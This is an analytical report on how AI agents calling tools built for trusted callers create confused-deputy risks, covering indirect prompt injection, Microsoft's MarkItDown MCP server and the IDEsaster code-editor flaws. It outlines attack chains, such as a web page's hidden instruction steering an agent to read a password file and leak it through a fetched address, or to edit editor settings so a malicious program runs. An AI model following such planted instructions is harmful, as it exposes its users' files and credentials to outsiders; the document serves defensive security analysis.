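# When AI agents can call tools built for trusted callers

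## What a tool assumes about its caller, and what an agent changes

Many everyday programs are built on the assumption that only trusted people or software will call them. For example, a support clerk might use a tool to issue refunds. The clerk reads a customer's complaint, decides that the company owes the customer money, and enters an order number and an amount. The tool checks that the clerk has signed in and sends the money. It does not check whether the customer deserves the refund, because that is the clerk's job. Suppose the company then gives its clerks an assistant, built on a language model, that reads customers' tickets and can issue refunds itself. If a customer writes an instruction to the assistant in a ticket and the assistant acts on it, the customer has influenced what the refund tool does without having an account on the system or the clerk's password.

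The refund tool's designers made an assumption that is no longer true, though the program has not changed and has no bug in the usual sense. The same has happened to file converters, code editors, databases and the systems that build and release software.

### Agents, tool calls and retrieved text

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* acknowledges. Here it means a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and issuing calls to tools. A tool is any function, program or service that an agent can call, whether or not anyone wrote it for agents. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, the tool call, which names an operation and gives values, called arguments, for its parameters. The software around the model passes that request on, and the result is added to the text the model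 uses to work out its next step. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), this matters for security because nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance, and it emerges from material that includes untrusted documents and the output of earlier tools.

A tool's caller is the party that sends it a request. Retrieved text is anything an agent reads while working that someone other than its user may have written, such as a web page, ticket or file. With an agent, the party whose text shaped a call may not be the caller.

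Much of the traffic between agents and tools now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard to replace the custom code needed for each new connection between a model and a data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. In the July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The agent's software requests the list of tools from the server, shows it to the model, and sends back a call with the chosen name and values. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It requires servers to validate their inputs and control access, but only recommends, with the word "should", that a human be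 able to refuse a call.

Most MCP servers are thin wrappers around an older interface, according to Wallarm, a security vendor. If so, they inherit whatever that interface assumed about its callers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

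Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In the earliest examples, the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly but places text where an application is likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions on that page even when the page's author had made them invisible to the human reader. It also showed, in test applications built on GPT-4, that retrieved text could control whether and how the application called other programs. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind, because that is the kind that matters for tools with trusted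 callers.

### Four assumptions about the caller

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and which parties its designers trust. Older tools often have a very short one, and many have none in writing, so the designers' expectations about callers show only in the checks they left out. It helps to separate four of these expectations, which appear below under names coined for this report.

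The *place assumption* is that only trusted people or programs can reach the tool. An office printer prints whatever arrives over the office network, since only staff can connect to it. The security documentation for Redis, a widely used database program, is unusually explicit about this assumption and describes a product for "trusted clients inside trusted environments". An agent running inside such an environment can reach everything there, and it brings in whatever text it fetches from outside.

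The *identity assumption* is that whoever holds the credential (a password, key or token) decided to make the request. A staff badge works this way, since the door opens for the badge and the log records that its owner came in. For the simplest credential, a fixed key, Surapani and colleagues note that possession is enough, so the service cannot tell an intended call from an injected one. Tokens that a user grants to an application are narrower, but permission to send email doesn't specify which message, to whom, or for what task. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes some MCP servers that establish authorisation once, store it, and reuse it for later calls without tying it to the party that triggered each one. The paper calls this flaw caller identity confusion.

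A pharmacy's label printer prints whatever dose the pharmacist types. Its makers relied on the *argument assumption*, that whoever fills in the values has no reason to abuse them. Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant to show how this assumption fails. The assistant had a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number, and a logged-in patient could get someone else's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a standing instruction telling the model to serve only the current patient. The direct request now failed, but a document with a hidden note asking for the other record succeeded. The fix that worked was to change the tool so that it checked the number against the logged-in patient's or, in a shorter version, took no number and read it from the session. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so it does not show how easily current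 models can be manipulated. The flaw in the tool does not depend on the model, because the original version would have returned the record for any number that any model passed to it.

The *attention assumption* is that a person sees what is happening and would notice something wrong. A word processor shows a prompt before it overwrites a file, but the prompt protects the file only if someone reads it. Agents can issue many calls in the time a person needs to read one, and the usual safeguard is to require confirmation for the risky ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that oversight may be illusory if users click through these prompts. Wallarm cites Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code, a coding agent, in which users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. That figure is second-hand, and a high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most of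 the requests may have deserved approval. It does suggest that the prompts rarely change the outcome.

These assumptions can fail separately or together. In Quarkslab's assistant, the right patient had logged in and the system had identified them correctly. The only mistake was trusting the patient number. In the refund office, more than one assumption fails at once, because the clerk's credential is used for a decision the clerk did not make and may never have seen.

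### Hardy's compiler

Long before language models, computer security had the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a protected directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the necessary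 licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler made that write with its own authority, which Tymshare had granted so that it could record the statistics. The user chose the file but had no right to write there. The operating system checked the compiler's authority but could not check who had chosen the file. A deputy acts with authority that someone else has given it. In Hardy's account, this one was confused because it carried authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

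Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found that none worked. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's own directory, it would break a useful feature. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some people had legitimate access there and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Banning writes to the billing file alone would leave every other sensitive file exposed. He also observed that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the compiler its licence. The refund tool was likewise correct when it was written and became wrong when the assistant arrived.

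His own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not have selected it as the output.

The agent case differs from the compiler case in two ways that affect the remedy. The person who misled the compiler was a user with an account and a known set of rights. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also assumes such a user. In its definition, a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent is allowed to access that resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

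That rule doesn't protect the refund office. The clerk may issue refunds, so (clerk, refunds) is in R, and an agent limited to the clerk's rights can still issue them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The customer lacks permission, but the check doesn't include the customer because the refund tool has no record of the customer making a request.

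An agent also changes how the request is put together. Tymshare's user filled in a field meant for file names, and a programmer could have identified that as the one value that came from outside. A model composes the entire call, including the choice of tool, from everything it has read, and nothing in the finished call marks where each part came from. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finance, without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email prompted the call.

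### The argument in premises

The cases differ in their technical detail, but one argument runs through them.

1. The tool is safe if its callers are trustworthy.
2. The tool's designers take a valid credential to show who the caller is.
3. An agent's call carries its user's credential, but may express the wishes of an outsider whose text the agent has read.
4. So a valid credential no longer shows what the tool's safety depends on, which is that a trusted party wanted this call.

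When an agent calls a tool, a credential that nobody has stolen or forged still correctly shows whose account the call came from, but it no longer supports the inference that the account holder decided on the request. People used to make that inference without noticing, because when a human is at the keyboard, the account holder and the person deciding are almost always the same. A stronger login therefore does not restore that inference. Surapani and colleagues point out that tokens usable only by the holder of a secret key hinder theft but do not prove that the model chose the call for an authorised purpose.

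An outsider can misuse a tool through an agent only if the outsider can place text where the agent will read it, the model acts on that text, and the tool can do something the outsider wants. Not every tool an agent can call is therefore in danger. For example, an agent that reads only its user's own notes does not meet the first condition.

Remedies differ in which of these statements they make false. Some rebuild the tool so that it no longer needs a trustworthy caller to be safe. Quarkslab's corrected tool is one example, and any independent check on a call just before it runs is another. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests such a check on a chain of agents in which one reviews proposed actions and another executes them. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a compromised routine that forged its approvals.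 The check blocked every unsafe action, all of which went through without it. When the researchers also gave the attacker the key that signs approvals, checking signatures no longer blocked any unsafe actions, but checking a separate list of permitted actions still blocked them all. A signature, like a credential, shows where an approval came from but doesn't establish that the action should be allowed. The list agreed with the researchers' own labels on all 60 test tasks, so the experiment shows that a correct policy holds under attack but doesn't test how hard it is to write one.

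Other remedies let the tool keep trusting its callers but change what the credential conveys. They replace the user's general token with a permission limited to one task, one recipient or one short period, or they attach a record of the sources that influenced the call. The tool then has better evidence than an account name. Surapani and colleagues regard the hard part as unsolved, because a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and there is no widely adopted vocabulary for turning such goals into limits that a service can enforce.

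The remaining approach is to prevent outsiders from influencing the call. Developers can keep untrusted text away from agents that hold powerful tools, train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or filter that text beforehand. A confirmation prompt has the same aim, since a user who reads and approves a call has chosen to make it, but it again assumes that the user is paying attention. Training and filtering are attractive because they would leave thousands of existing tools unchanged.

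### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The paper argues against security professionals' assumption that they have seen prompt injection before and know how it will turn out.

The earlier problem arose in websites that build database commands in the language SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command, and so read or alter the database's contents. Parameterised queries fix this. The site sends the command with gaps in it and sends the visitor's input separately, as values for the gaps. The database engine processes commands and values differently, so it never treats the input as an instruction, and the fix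 is complete wherever developers apply it.

A language model makes no such distinction between instructions and data. As David C describes it, the model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the developer's instructions and a stranger's document are both part of that text. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to give such passages less weight. In his view, these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, so they reduce an attacker's chance of success but do not eliminate it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind SQL injection has, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

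David C bases this claim on how models work, not on measurement, and hedges it accordingly ("may never", "a good chance"). The claim also covers only the model itself, and software around a model can keep instructions and data apart even if the model cannot. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such design, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. This is compatible with David C's advice to prioritize safeguards that limit what the system can do, and that do not depend on a model, over attempts to keep malicious text out.

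He tests a design by asking what the worst outcome would be if an attacker could call the model's tools directly. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes on prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the refund office, an assistant that had just read a customer's ticket could then do only what the customer can do, which does not include issuing refunds. The rule closes the gap by removing the ability the company wanted the assistant for. To keep that ability, the company has to work out which refunds the tool may safely grant to an untrusted caller.

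## A document converter that opens any address it is given: Microsoft MarkItDown

MarkItDown is an open-source Python library from Microsoft that converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with ordinary characters. Language models handle Markdown well, so developers often convert files to it before giving them to a model. The library accepts Word and Excel files, images, HTML pages and text formats such as CSV and JSON, according to Real Python's *Python MarkItDown*.

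The MarkItDown library runs with the privileges of the process that calls it, as Python's `open()` function does, so it can read any file that process can read. Its documentation therefore advises developers to check or restrict untrusted input before using it, and to call the narrowest conversion function that meets their needs. One function accepts only data that the program has already opened, another opens files on the local disk, and a third fetches whatever is at a given address.

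This division of labour is reasonable for a library. Python's `open()` doesn't check who chose a file name either. The programmer calling the library knows whether a name came from the program's own settings or from a stranger's web form, and can add a check where one is needed. The library relies on the argument assumption, but programmers can read about this in its documentation and act on the warning.

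### One tool, any address

Microsoft also publishes an MCP server that lets agents use the library. The server's README, reproduced in Glama's directory entry *markitdown-mcp*, describes a single tool that takes one argument, an address. The address can point to a web page or a file on the machine, or contain the data itself.

According to OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, the tool passes that argument to the library function that accepts any kind of address. If the address names a local file, the library extracts the path, opens the file and returns its contents. The server thus uses one of the broad functions that the library's documentation tells developers to be careful with, and lets the model choose the address.

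By default, an agent's software starts the server itself and exchanges messages with it directly. The server can also listen for web requests on a local port, where other programs can reach it. It then accepts connections only from the same machine unless someone changes the setting. The server has no authentication and runs with the privileges of whoever started it.

The README describes the package as meant for "local use, with local trusted agents". It warns that any process or user on the machine can reach the server, and that the tool can read any file its user can, "or any data from the network". It also suggests running the server in a container, a sealed-off environment that can access only the folders its owner shares with it. Some developers may have seen only the shorter warning in Socket's package listing, *markitdown-mcp*, whose copy of the README doesn't mention trusted agents.

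### From a web page to a private file

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three suppliers. The agent gives the converter the address of each supplier's page and gets text back. One page contains an instruction for the agent to convert another document, and gives the address of a password file on the user's computer. If the agent follows the instruction, its next call differs from the earlier ones only in the address. The converter opens the file with the user's privileges and returns the contents to the agent.

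The agent would still have to send the passwords to the page's author. It could do this with an email tool or with the converter itself, because a web address can carry data, and fetching the address delivers that data to whoever runs the site. An agent with no other tool could therefore read the hostile page, open the private file and send out the passwords.

OX Security's demonstration involved no language model, so it doesn't show that this route works against MarkItDown. Two advisories from May 2025 describe the route for Markdownify, a similar server by an independent developer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of known flaws, an attacker can read arbitrary files by writing a prompt that the application running the agent then accesses. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes a second flaw, which lets an attacker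 use such a prompt to make three of the server's conversion tools request addresses of the attacker's choosing, and then read the responses. INCIBE lists all versions as affected by the second flaw, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) lists only those before 1.0.0. Neither advisory reports how often models followed such a prompt.

### Requests from inside a private network

The second Markdownify flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider could not usefully send directly. Companies often run services that only machines on their own network can reach, and many of these services require no password for that reason. A server inside the network that fetches any address on request gives outsiders a way to reach those services. *Otto Support*, a series of posts by the security firm Bishop Fox, lists administration panels,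 internal web services and cloud metadata services among the targets.

A cloud metadata service gives a rented machine information about itself. On Amazon's cloud, a program can query a fixed address that works only from inside the machine and learn, for example, which network the machine is on. If the customer has assigned the machine a role, meaning a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account, the service also provides temporary credentials for that role. Programmers then don't have to store passwords in their code.

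Version 1 of the service answers any ordinary web request from inside the machine. It relies entirely on the place assumption, since it checks nothing else about the caller. If a converter on that machine fetches the service's address, it receives the credentials and returns them as if they were a document.

Under version 2, a program must first send a PUT request, the type web software normally uses to submit data, with a special header (a labelled line that accompanies a request). It receives a temporary token, which it must include in a header of every later request. Someone who influences a call to MarkItDown controls only the address. The converter sends a GET request, the type browsers use to load a page, and its tool has no argument for changing the type or adding a header, so it cannot obtain the token or present it.

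Version 2 helps only where the owner has turned version 1 off, because Amazon allows a machine to accept both. It doesn't protect private files or other services on the network, and it would not stop a tool that let its caller set the request type and headers as well as the address.

### What OX Security and BlueRock found

Both companies, which sell security products for AI software, reported that MarkItDown's server opens any address it receives, but they had different attackers in mind.

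In the attack OX Security describes, a malicious program already running on the developer's machine connects to the server's local port and requests a file, which the server returns. No agent is involved. This attack doesn't work in the default setup, where the agent's software starts the server and communicates with it directly, because the server isn't listening on a port. Even in that setup, an agent that reads a hostile page could still pass the server a harmful address.

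In January 2026, BlueRock reported that when the server runs on an Amazon machine with version 1 of the metadata service, a caller can obtain the credentials of the machine's role. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read* (2026) quotes BlueRock's description of the possible caller as "any user, agent, or attacker". This includes an agent acting on a stranger's text, but the finding doesn't depend on one. The damage depends on the permissions the owner gave the role, and a machine without a role has no such credentials.

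BlueRock also analysed more than 7,000 public MCP servers and judged that 36.7 percent, or roughly 2,600, were potentially open to similar attacks. The only available indication of its method is in its *MCP Trust Registry*, where it describes its ratings of public servers as "code-level evaluations". This suggests that BlueRock looked for risky patterns in the servers' code rather than attacking running servers.

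If so, "potentially" is an important qualification. Examining code can show that a server fetches an address without restricting it, but not whether an outsider can influence the address, whether the server's network contains anything worth reaching, or whether a firewall blocks the request. The registry drops the qualification and calls the same 36.7 percent "vulnerable", which code alone can't establish.

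Other research suggests that far fewer flaws may be exploitable than are flagged. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code for vulnerabilities, and found that 4.1 percent of those it identified were exploitable. Their method and range of flaws differ from BlueRock's, so multiplying the two percentages would not give a valid estimate. *Rethinking MCP Security*, which assembled a large collection of running servers for testing, also describes the reliability of existing security scanners as unclear.

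Stanciuc (2026) provides firmer evidence that unrelated teams make the same mistake. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* describes how five organisations repaired SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, contacted them. Google published an advisory for its flaw, but several of the other accounts rest on Mohiuddin's word. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, one that checked each address against a list of approved sites and another that fetched any address. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

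### Microsoft's reply

OX Security reported its finding to Microsoft on 8 December 2025. Microsoft answered that the behaviour "is working as designed and does not represent a security vulnerability". The server runs with the privileges of the user who starts it and never raises them. The documentation states that the server has no authentication, and by default only local processes can connect. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* records that the finding received no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.

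This is a good answer to OX Security's attack. A malicious program running under the user's account can usually open the user's files without a converter. A program gains something only if the server can read what the program can't, for instance because the program runs under another user's account on the same machine, or in a sandbox that blocks files but allows local connections. Those cases exist, and the README's warning about other local users covers the first, but OX Security's label, "local privilege escalation", fits only such cases.

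Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes Microsoft's separate response to BlueRock's finding. A spokesperson saw no significant risk to customers, because a user would have to "deliberately employ the feature in a way that is outside its intended design". That is plausible when a person types the address, since few people would knowingly ask a document converter for their own cloud credentials.

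Taken together, the two replies restate all four assumptions about the caller, and each one fails when the agent reads outside text.

- *Place.* Only local processes can connect, but the agent is a local process, and it brings in text from elsewhere.
- *Identity.* The server has only its user's privileges, but the user who started it did not decide on each later call. The operating-system account does the work of a credential here.
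- *Argument.* Misuse supposedly takes a user who deliberately supplies a strange address, but the model supplies the address and may have taken it from a web page.
- *Attention.* A deliberate act also implies a person who knows what is happening, whereas the user in the supplier example asked for a comparison and may never see the extra call.

The server still gains no privileges, but the web page's author, who had no access to the machine, can now choose which of its files the server opens.

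The README's phrase "local trusted agents" doesn't justify the design either. A user may have good reason to trust that an agent's developer is honest and that the software does what it should, but that trust doesn't extend to everything the agent reads. People use this converter largely to give agents documents that somebody else wrote, so ordinary use undermines the condition its safety depends on. A better model might ignore the hostile instruction, but specialists disagree about how far to rely on that.

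Microsoft's own researchers have since shown, in a different product, that running locally is weak protection. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on AutoGen Studio, a program for building prototype agents. A web page that a browsing agent opened could reach an MCP connection on the same machine and start arbitrary programs. The researchers wrote that the attack crossed the "localhost trust boundary that many developer tools rely on". MarkItDown's server opens documents and does not start programs, so the possible damage is different, but Microsoft's defence of it depends on the same boundary.

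Bishop Fox recommends that MarkItDown listen only on the local machine. This keeps out strangers on the network but does not restrict an agent on the same machine. Bishop Fox's general advice on SSRF is more useful. A server should look up the IP address behind a site's name and refuse private addresses, because an attacker can register an innocent-looking name that points inside the network. It should repeat the check whenever a site redirects it. Google's fix included protection against misleading names and lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

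Such checks are easy to get wrong. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported an SSRF flaw in the address-validation functions of another server by Markdownify's developer. For local files, the container that Microsoft suggests is simpler and more dependable, because the server cannot read files the owner has not shared, whatever address the model supplies. But a container alone does not stop the server from fetching internal web addresses.

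Microsoft could fairly object that the tool is meant to open any address and would be of little use if it couldn't read a user's files. Hardy met the same difficulty with the compiler, where the obvious bans also removed legitimate uses. Instead of a ban, the server could let its owner choose at installation which folders and networks it may use. The owner already knows which to allow, while the model would have to infer this from text that an attacker may have partly written.

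### A hostile document and a hostile choice of document

The manual for pandoc, an older program that converts between many document formats, also warns users that a document's author may be malicious. An HTML page, for example, can contain an iframe, an element that displays another page or file inside the first. When pandoc reads the page, it tries to fetch that content too. If a website uses pandoc to convert strangers' pages, a stranger can use an iframe to obtain a private file from the website's server or make the server send a request into its own network. Pandoc's sandbox option prevents such attacks by limiting the program to the files its caller named.

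In the pandoc iframe case, the user chooses the document, and something inside it makes the converter open something else. MarkItDown's server can cause harm even when the document contains nothing malicious and the converter handles it correctly. If an agent asks for a password file, the harm comes from the choice to open it. A sandbox that trusts the caller's choice of file doesn't prevent this, and pandoc will convert a password file that an agent names even with its sandbox switched on.

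A newer converter, all2md, treats every input as potentially hostile and turns off remote fetching and local file access by default. Its *Threat Model and Security Architecture* describes settings for HTML pages that let a developer permit local files from named folders only. These settings also protect against a hostile document, by restricting what a page can pull in. A developer would need a separate restriction on which documents a caller may request.

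Neither restriction would have kept the supplier's instruction away from the agent. The user wanted that page, and its only harmful content was a sentence that any accurate converter would preserve.

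## Code editors whose features assumed a person at the keyboard: the IDEsaster findings

Developers write software in a code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), which also checks the code for mistakes and starts other programs. Many editors now include an agent that can read and change a project's files. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a set of flaws in these products under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he found more than 30 in about six months and that 24 received CVE numbers.

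MarkItDown's server opens the private file itself when an agent gives it a harmful address. In Marzouk's attacks, the agent only saves a file, which it has permission to do. The editor then treats the new contents as if the developer had typed them, and sends a web request or starts a program.

### Three features built for a developer's own edits

Many programs keep their settings in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema and uses it to mark mistakes and suggest completions. Downloading the schema was reasonable while developers edited the files themselves, because the address contained only what they had put there. The feature relies on the argument assumption about whoever fills in the address.

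A stranger's project could already make an editor contact a website this way, but an address written in advance can't contain a secret from the developer's machine. In Marzouk's attack, the agent first reads a sensitive file, then writes a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's site and includes the stolen text. When the editor requests the schema, it sends that text to the attacker.

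Editors also depend on other programs. To check PHP code, for example, Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) runs the copy of PHP at a location given in its settings. That location varies between machines, so developers must be able to change it, and a settings file inside the project lets a team share its choices. The editor makes the identity assumption here because it treats a saved setting as the decision of the person whose account it runs under. In Marzouk's attack, the agent points the setting to a malicious program, which the editor then runs with the developer's privileges. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes a version in which the agent first rewrites an executable file already in the project.

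Developers who work on several folders at once can list them in a workspace file, along with settings for the whole group. New settings take effect immediately, which is convenient because a person who has just changed one usually wants to see the result. This design assumes that someone at the keyboard knows what has changed. But an agent can edit the workspace file while the developer is reading something else. The Hacker News reports that an attacker's code can then run without the developer doing anything, even reopening the workspace.

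### Why the agent's list of tools doesn't reveal the danger

All three attacks have the same steps. First, outside text influences the agent. The text might come from a web page the developer asks about, a README file, or an MCP server that passes on a stranger's comment, and it may contain characters that people can't see but a model can read. The agent then makes an edit it has permission to make, and the editor reacts to that edit.

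That reaction is not a tool call. Suppose an agent has three tools, which read a file, search the project and write a file inside the workspace. None can contact a website or run a program, so the agent looks fairly safe even if an attacker chooses every argument. David C's test, which asks what an attacker could do by calling the tools directly, gives the wrong answer if a security reviewer considers only the tools. The reviewer must also find out which other programs read the files the agent can write, and what those programs do when the files change.

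Features other than the ones Marzouk used have the same problem. Visual Studio Code's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* warns that the changes agents write directly to disk can trigger watch tasks, which run whenever certain files change. If a developer has a task that rebuilds and tests the project after every edit, an agent with no permission to run commands can still get its code to run by saving it.

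Earlier attacks on coding agents exploited a flaw in one of an agent's tools or had the agent change its own configuration, according to The Hacker News. The agent's maker can address these by fixing the tool or protecting the configuration file, but neither repair affects what the editor does with other files.

Asking the developer to approve each edit would help against the two attacks that change program locations and workspace files. Both depend on automatic approval, which was the default for files inside the workspace, so a developer who read the proposed change could stop them. The schema attack is harder to stop this way because the data is sent before the developer can reject the edit. Tom's Hardware reports that showing developers a preview of the changes did not prevent the request, presumably because the editor checks the proposed text as soon as it displays it.

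### What "every product" means

Marzouk told The Hacker News that his attack chains affected "each and every AI IDE tested", including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The article doesn't say how many products he tested or how he chose them, so his result can't be used to estimate what share of all AI IDEs is vulnerable.

The products in that sample are also closely related. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of VS Code, while Copilot, Roo Code and Cline can run inside it. A single feature of VS Code could therefore account for a flaw in all six. Separate teams develop VS Code, the JetBrains editors and Zed, yet Tom's Hardware reports that all of them fetched the schema, which is better evidence of a widespread mistake.

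The count of more than 30 vulnerabilities likewise exaggerates the number of distinct design errors. The Hacker News lists ten CVE numbers for attacks that use just the three features above.

These numbers also don't measure how easily an attacker can influence the model, and the article gives no success rates for that step. According to the podcast Resilient Cyber's summary of an interview with Marzouk, relatively simple prompts are enough for some attacks. Roger Grimes, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, told ReversingLabs that he knew of no real-world attack involving both AI and an IDE. The research is strongest on what the editor does after a harmful edit, and that behaviour doesn't depend on which model made the edit.

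### How vendors responded

The response varied by product and by feature. The table shows the outcomes that The Hacker News reported in December 2025.

| Feature | Received a CVE number | No CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a remote schema | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro; Claude Code issued a security warning |
| Settings that give a program's location | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code issued a security warning |
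| Workspace configuration | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show that the vendor has fixed it, and a warning leaves it to the user to avoid the danger.

Cursor fixed the schema flaw by turning off schema downloads by default. In a June 2026 thread on its user forum, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a developer complained that this removed suggestions and explanations even in basic project files, and asked for a VS Code setting that permits downloads only from listed sites. A Cursor employee replied that the company had not yet adopted that setting, and suggested turning downloads on only in trusted projects. The developer objected that an agent in a trusted project could still read private files elsewhere on the machine and send them out. The employee agreed, and said that a list of permitted sites would be the proper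 solution.

VS Code began restricting agents' edits before Marzouk published. From September 2025, according to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), an agent had to ask before changing system folders, files outside the workspace, or dotfiles, which have names beginning with a dot and often hold settings. The release notes don't attribute the change to Marzouk's reports, and their list of defaults doesn't mention workspace files, whose names need not begin with a dot.

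By late 2026, VS Code's documentation was more explicit about the remaining gaps. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that some file edits may still go through without confirmation, and tells developers to specify which files need it. The "Keep" button only acknowledges an edit that the agent has already saved. VS Code also offers a sandbox that restricts the commands an agent runs and any programs those commands start. The agent's built-in editing tool is outside this sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't stop that tool from making a harmful change to a settings file.

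Researchers have continued to find related flaws. The Hacker News reported, alongside Marzouk's findings, that OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran commands from a project's configuration at startup without asking the user. *Vibe Check* (Ryciak, 2026) catalogues attacks on Codex, Kiro, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and other products. Some needed one click from the user and others none. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws and were still working on others.

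### "Secure for AI"

Marzouk blames the assistants' makers, who he told The Hacker News "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" and treat its features as safe because they have existed for years. He proposes a principle called "Secure for AI", which holds that developers should explicitly consider how a system's present and planned AI components could use or misuse it when they design and configure it.

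The IDEsaster findings show that companies released agents without adequately restricting the features around them, but not what those companies considered beforehand. A company might have known about schema downloads and kept them because developers value them, as the complaints on Cursor's forum suggest. Responsibility is also divided when one company builds on another's editor. Microsoft added the list of permitted sites to VS Code, but Cursor's users had to wait for Cursor to adopt it.

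The principle extends "secure by design", which already calls for makers to consider misuse before they release a product. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that Marzouk's contribution was to make the gap specific by identifying features that were safe when people operated them and became unsafe when agents could. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd suggested applying the principle by assessing every feature as if a malicious AI were acting on the developer's behalf. That would have exposed the schema problem, because the assessor would have to ask what such an AI could put in the address. This kind of assessment doesn't settle whether to remove the feature, limit it or accept the risk.

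### What workspace trust covers

Editors already had a defence against hostile project files, which is a fair objection to Marzouk's claim. VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in 2021 to stop unfamiliar projects from running code automatically. Until the developer trusts a folder, it stays in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits tasks, debugging, extensions and some of the project's settings. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* gives the PHP location as an example of a restricted setting, because changing it could run a malicious program. Zed has a similar mode that ignores a project's settings and tasks. The makers of these editors did include project files in their threat models, at least when a stranger had written them.

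Restricted Mode also disables agents in VS Code. If a developer downloads a project with hostile instructions in its README and leaves the folder restricted, no agent can follow them. This protects against one of the routes Marzouk describes and fits his advice to use these products only with trusted projects and files.

But an agent can work only in a folder that the developer has trusted, and in a trusted folder the editor applies settings and runs tasks as usual. Workspace Trust therefore doesn't restrict how the editor responds to an agent's harmful edits.

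An attacker can use the agent to change a project's settings even when the developer was right to trust the folder. For example, a developer might open their own company's project and ask the agent to investigate a bug reported by a member of the public. If the report contains a hidden instruction and the agent follows it, the agent can write the attacker's chosen value into the settings. The project's authors are still trustworthy, but they did not choose that value. Workspace Trust doesn't catch this because the developer decides only once whether to trust a folder and its authors, and that decision covers every later change.

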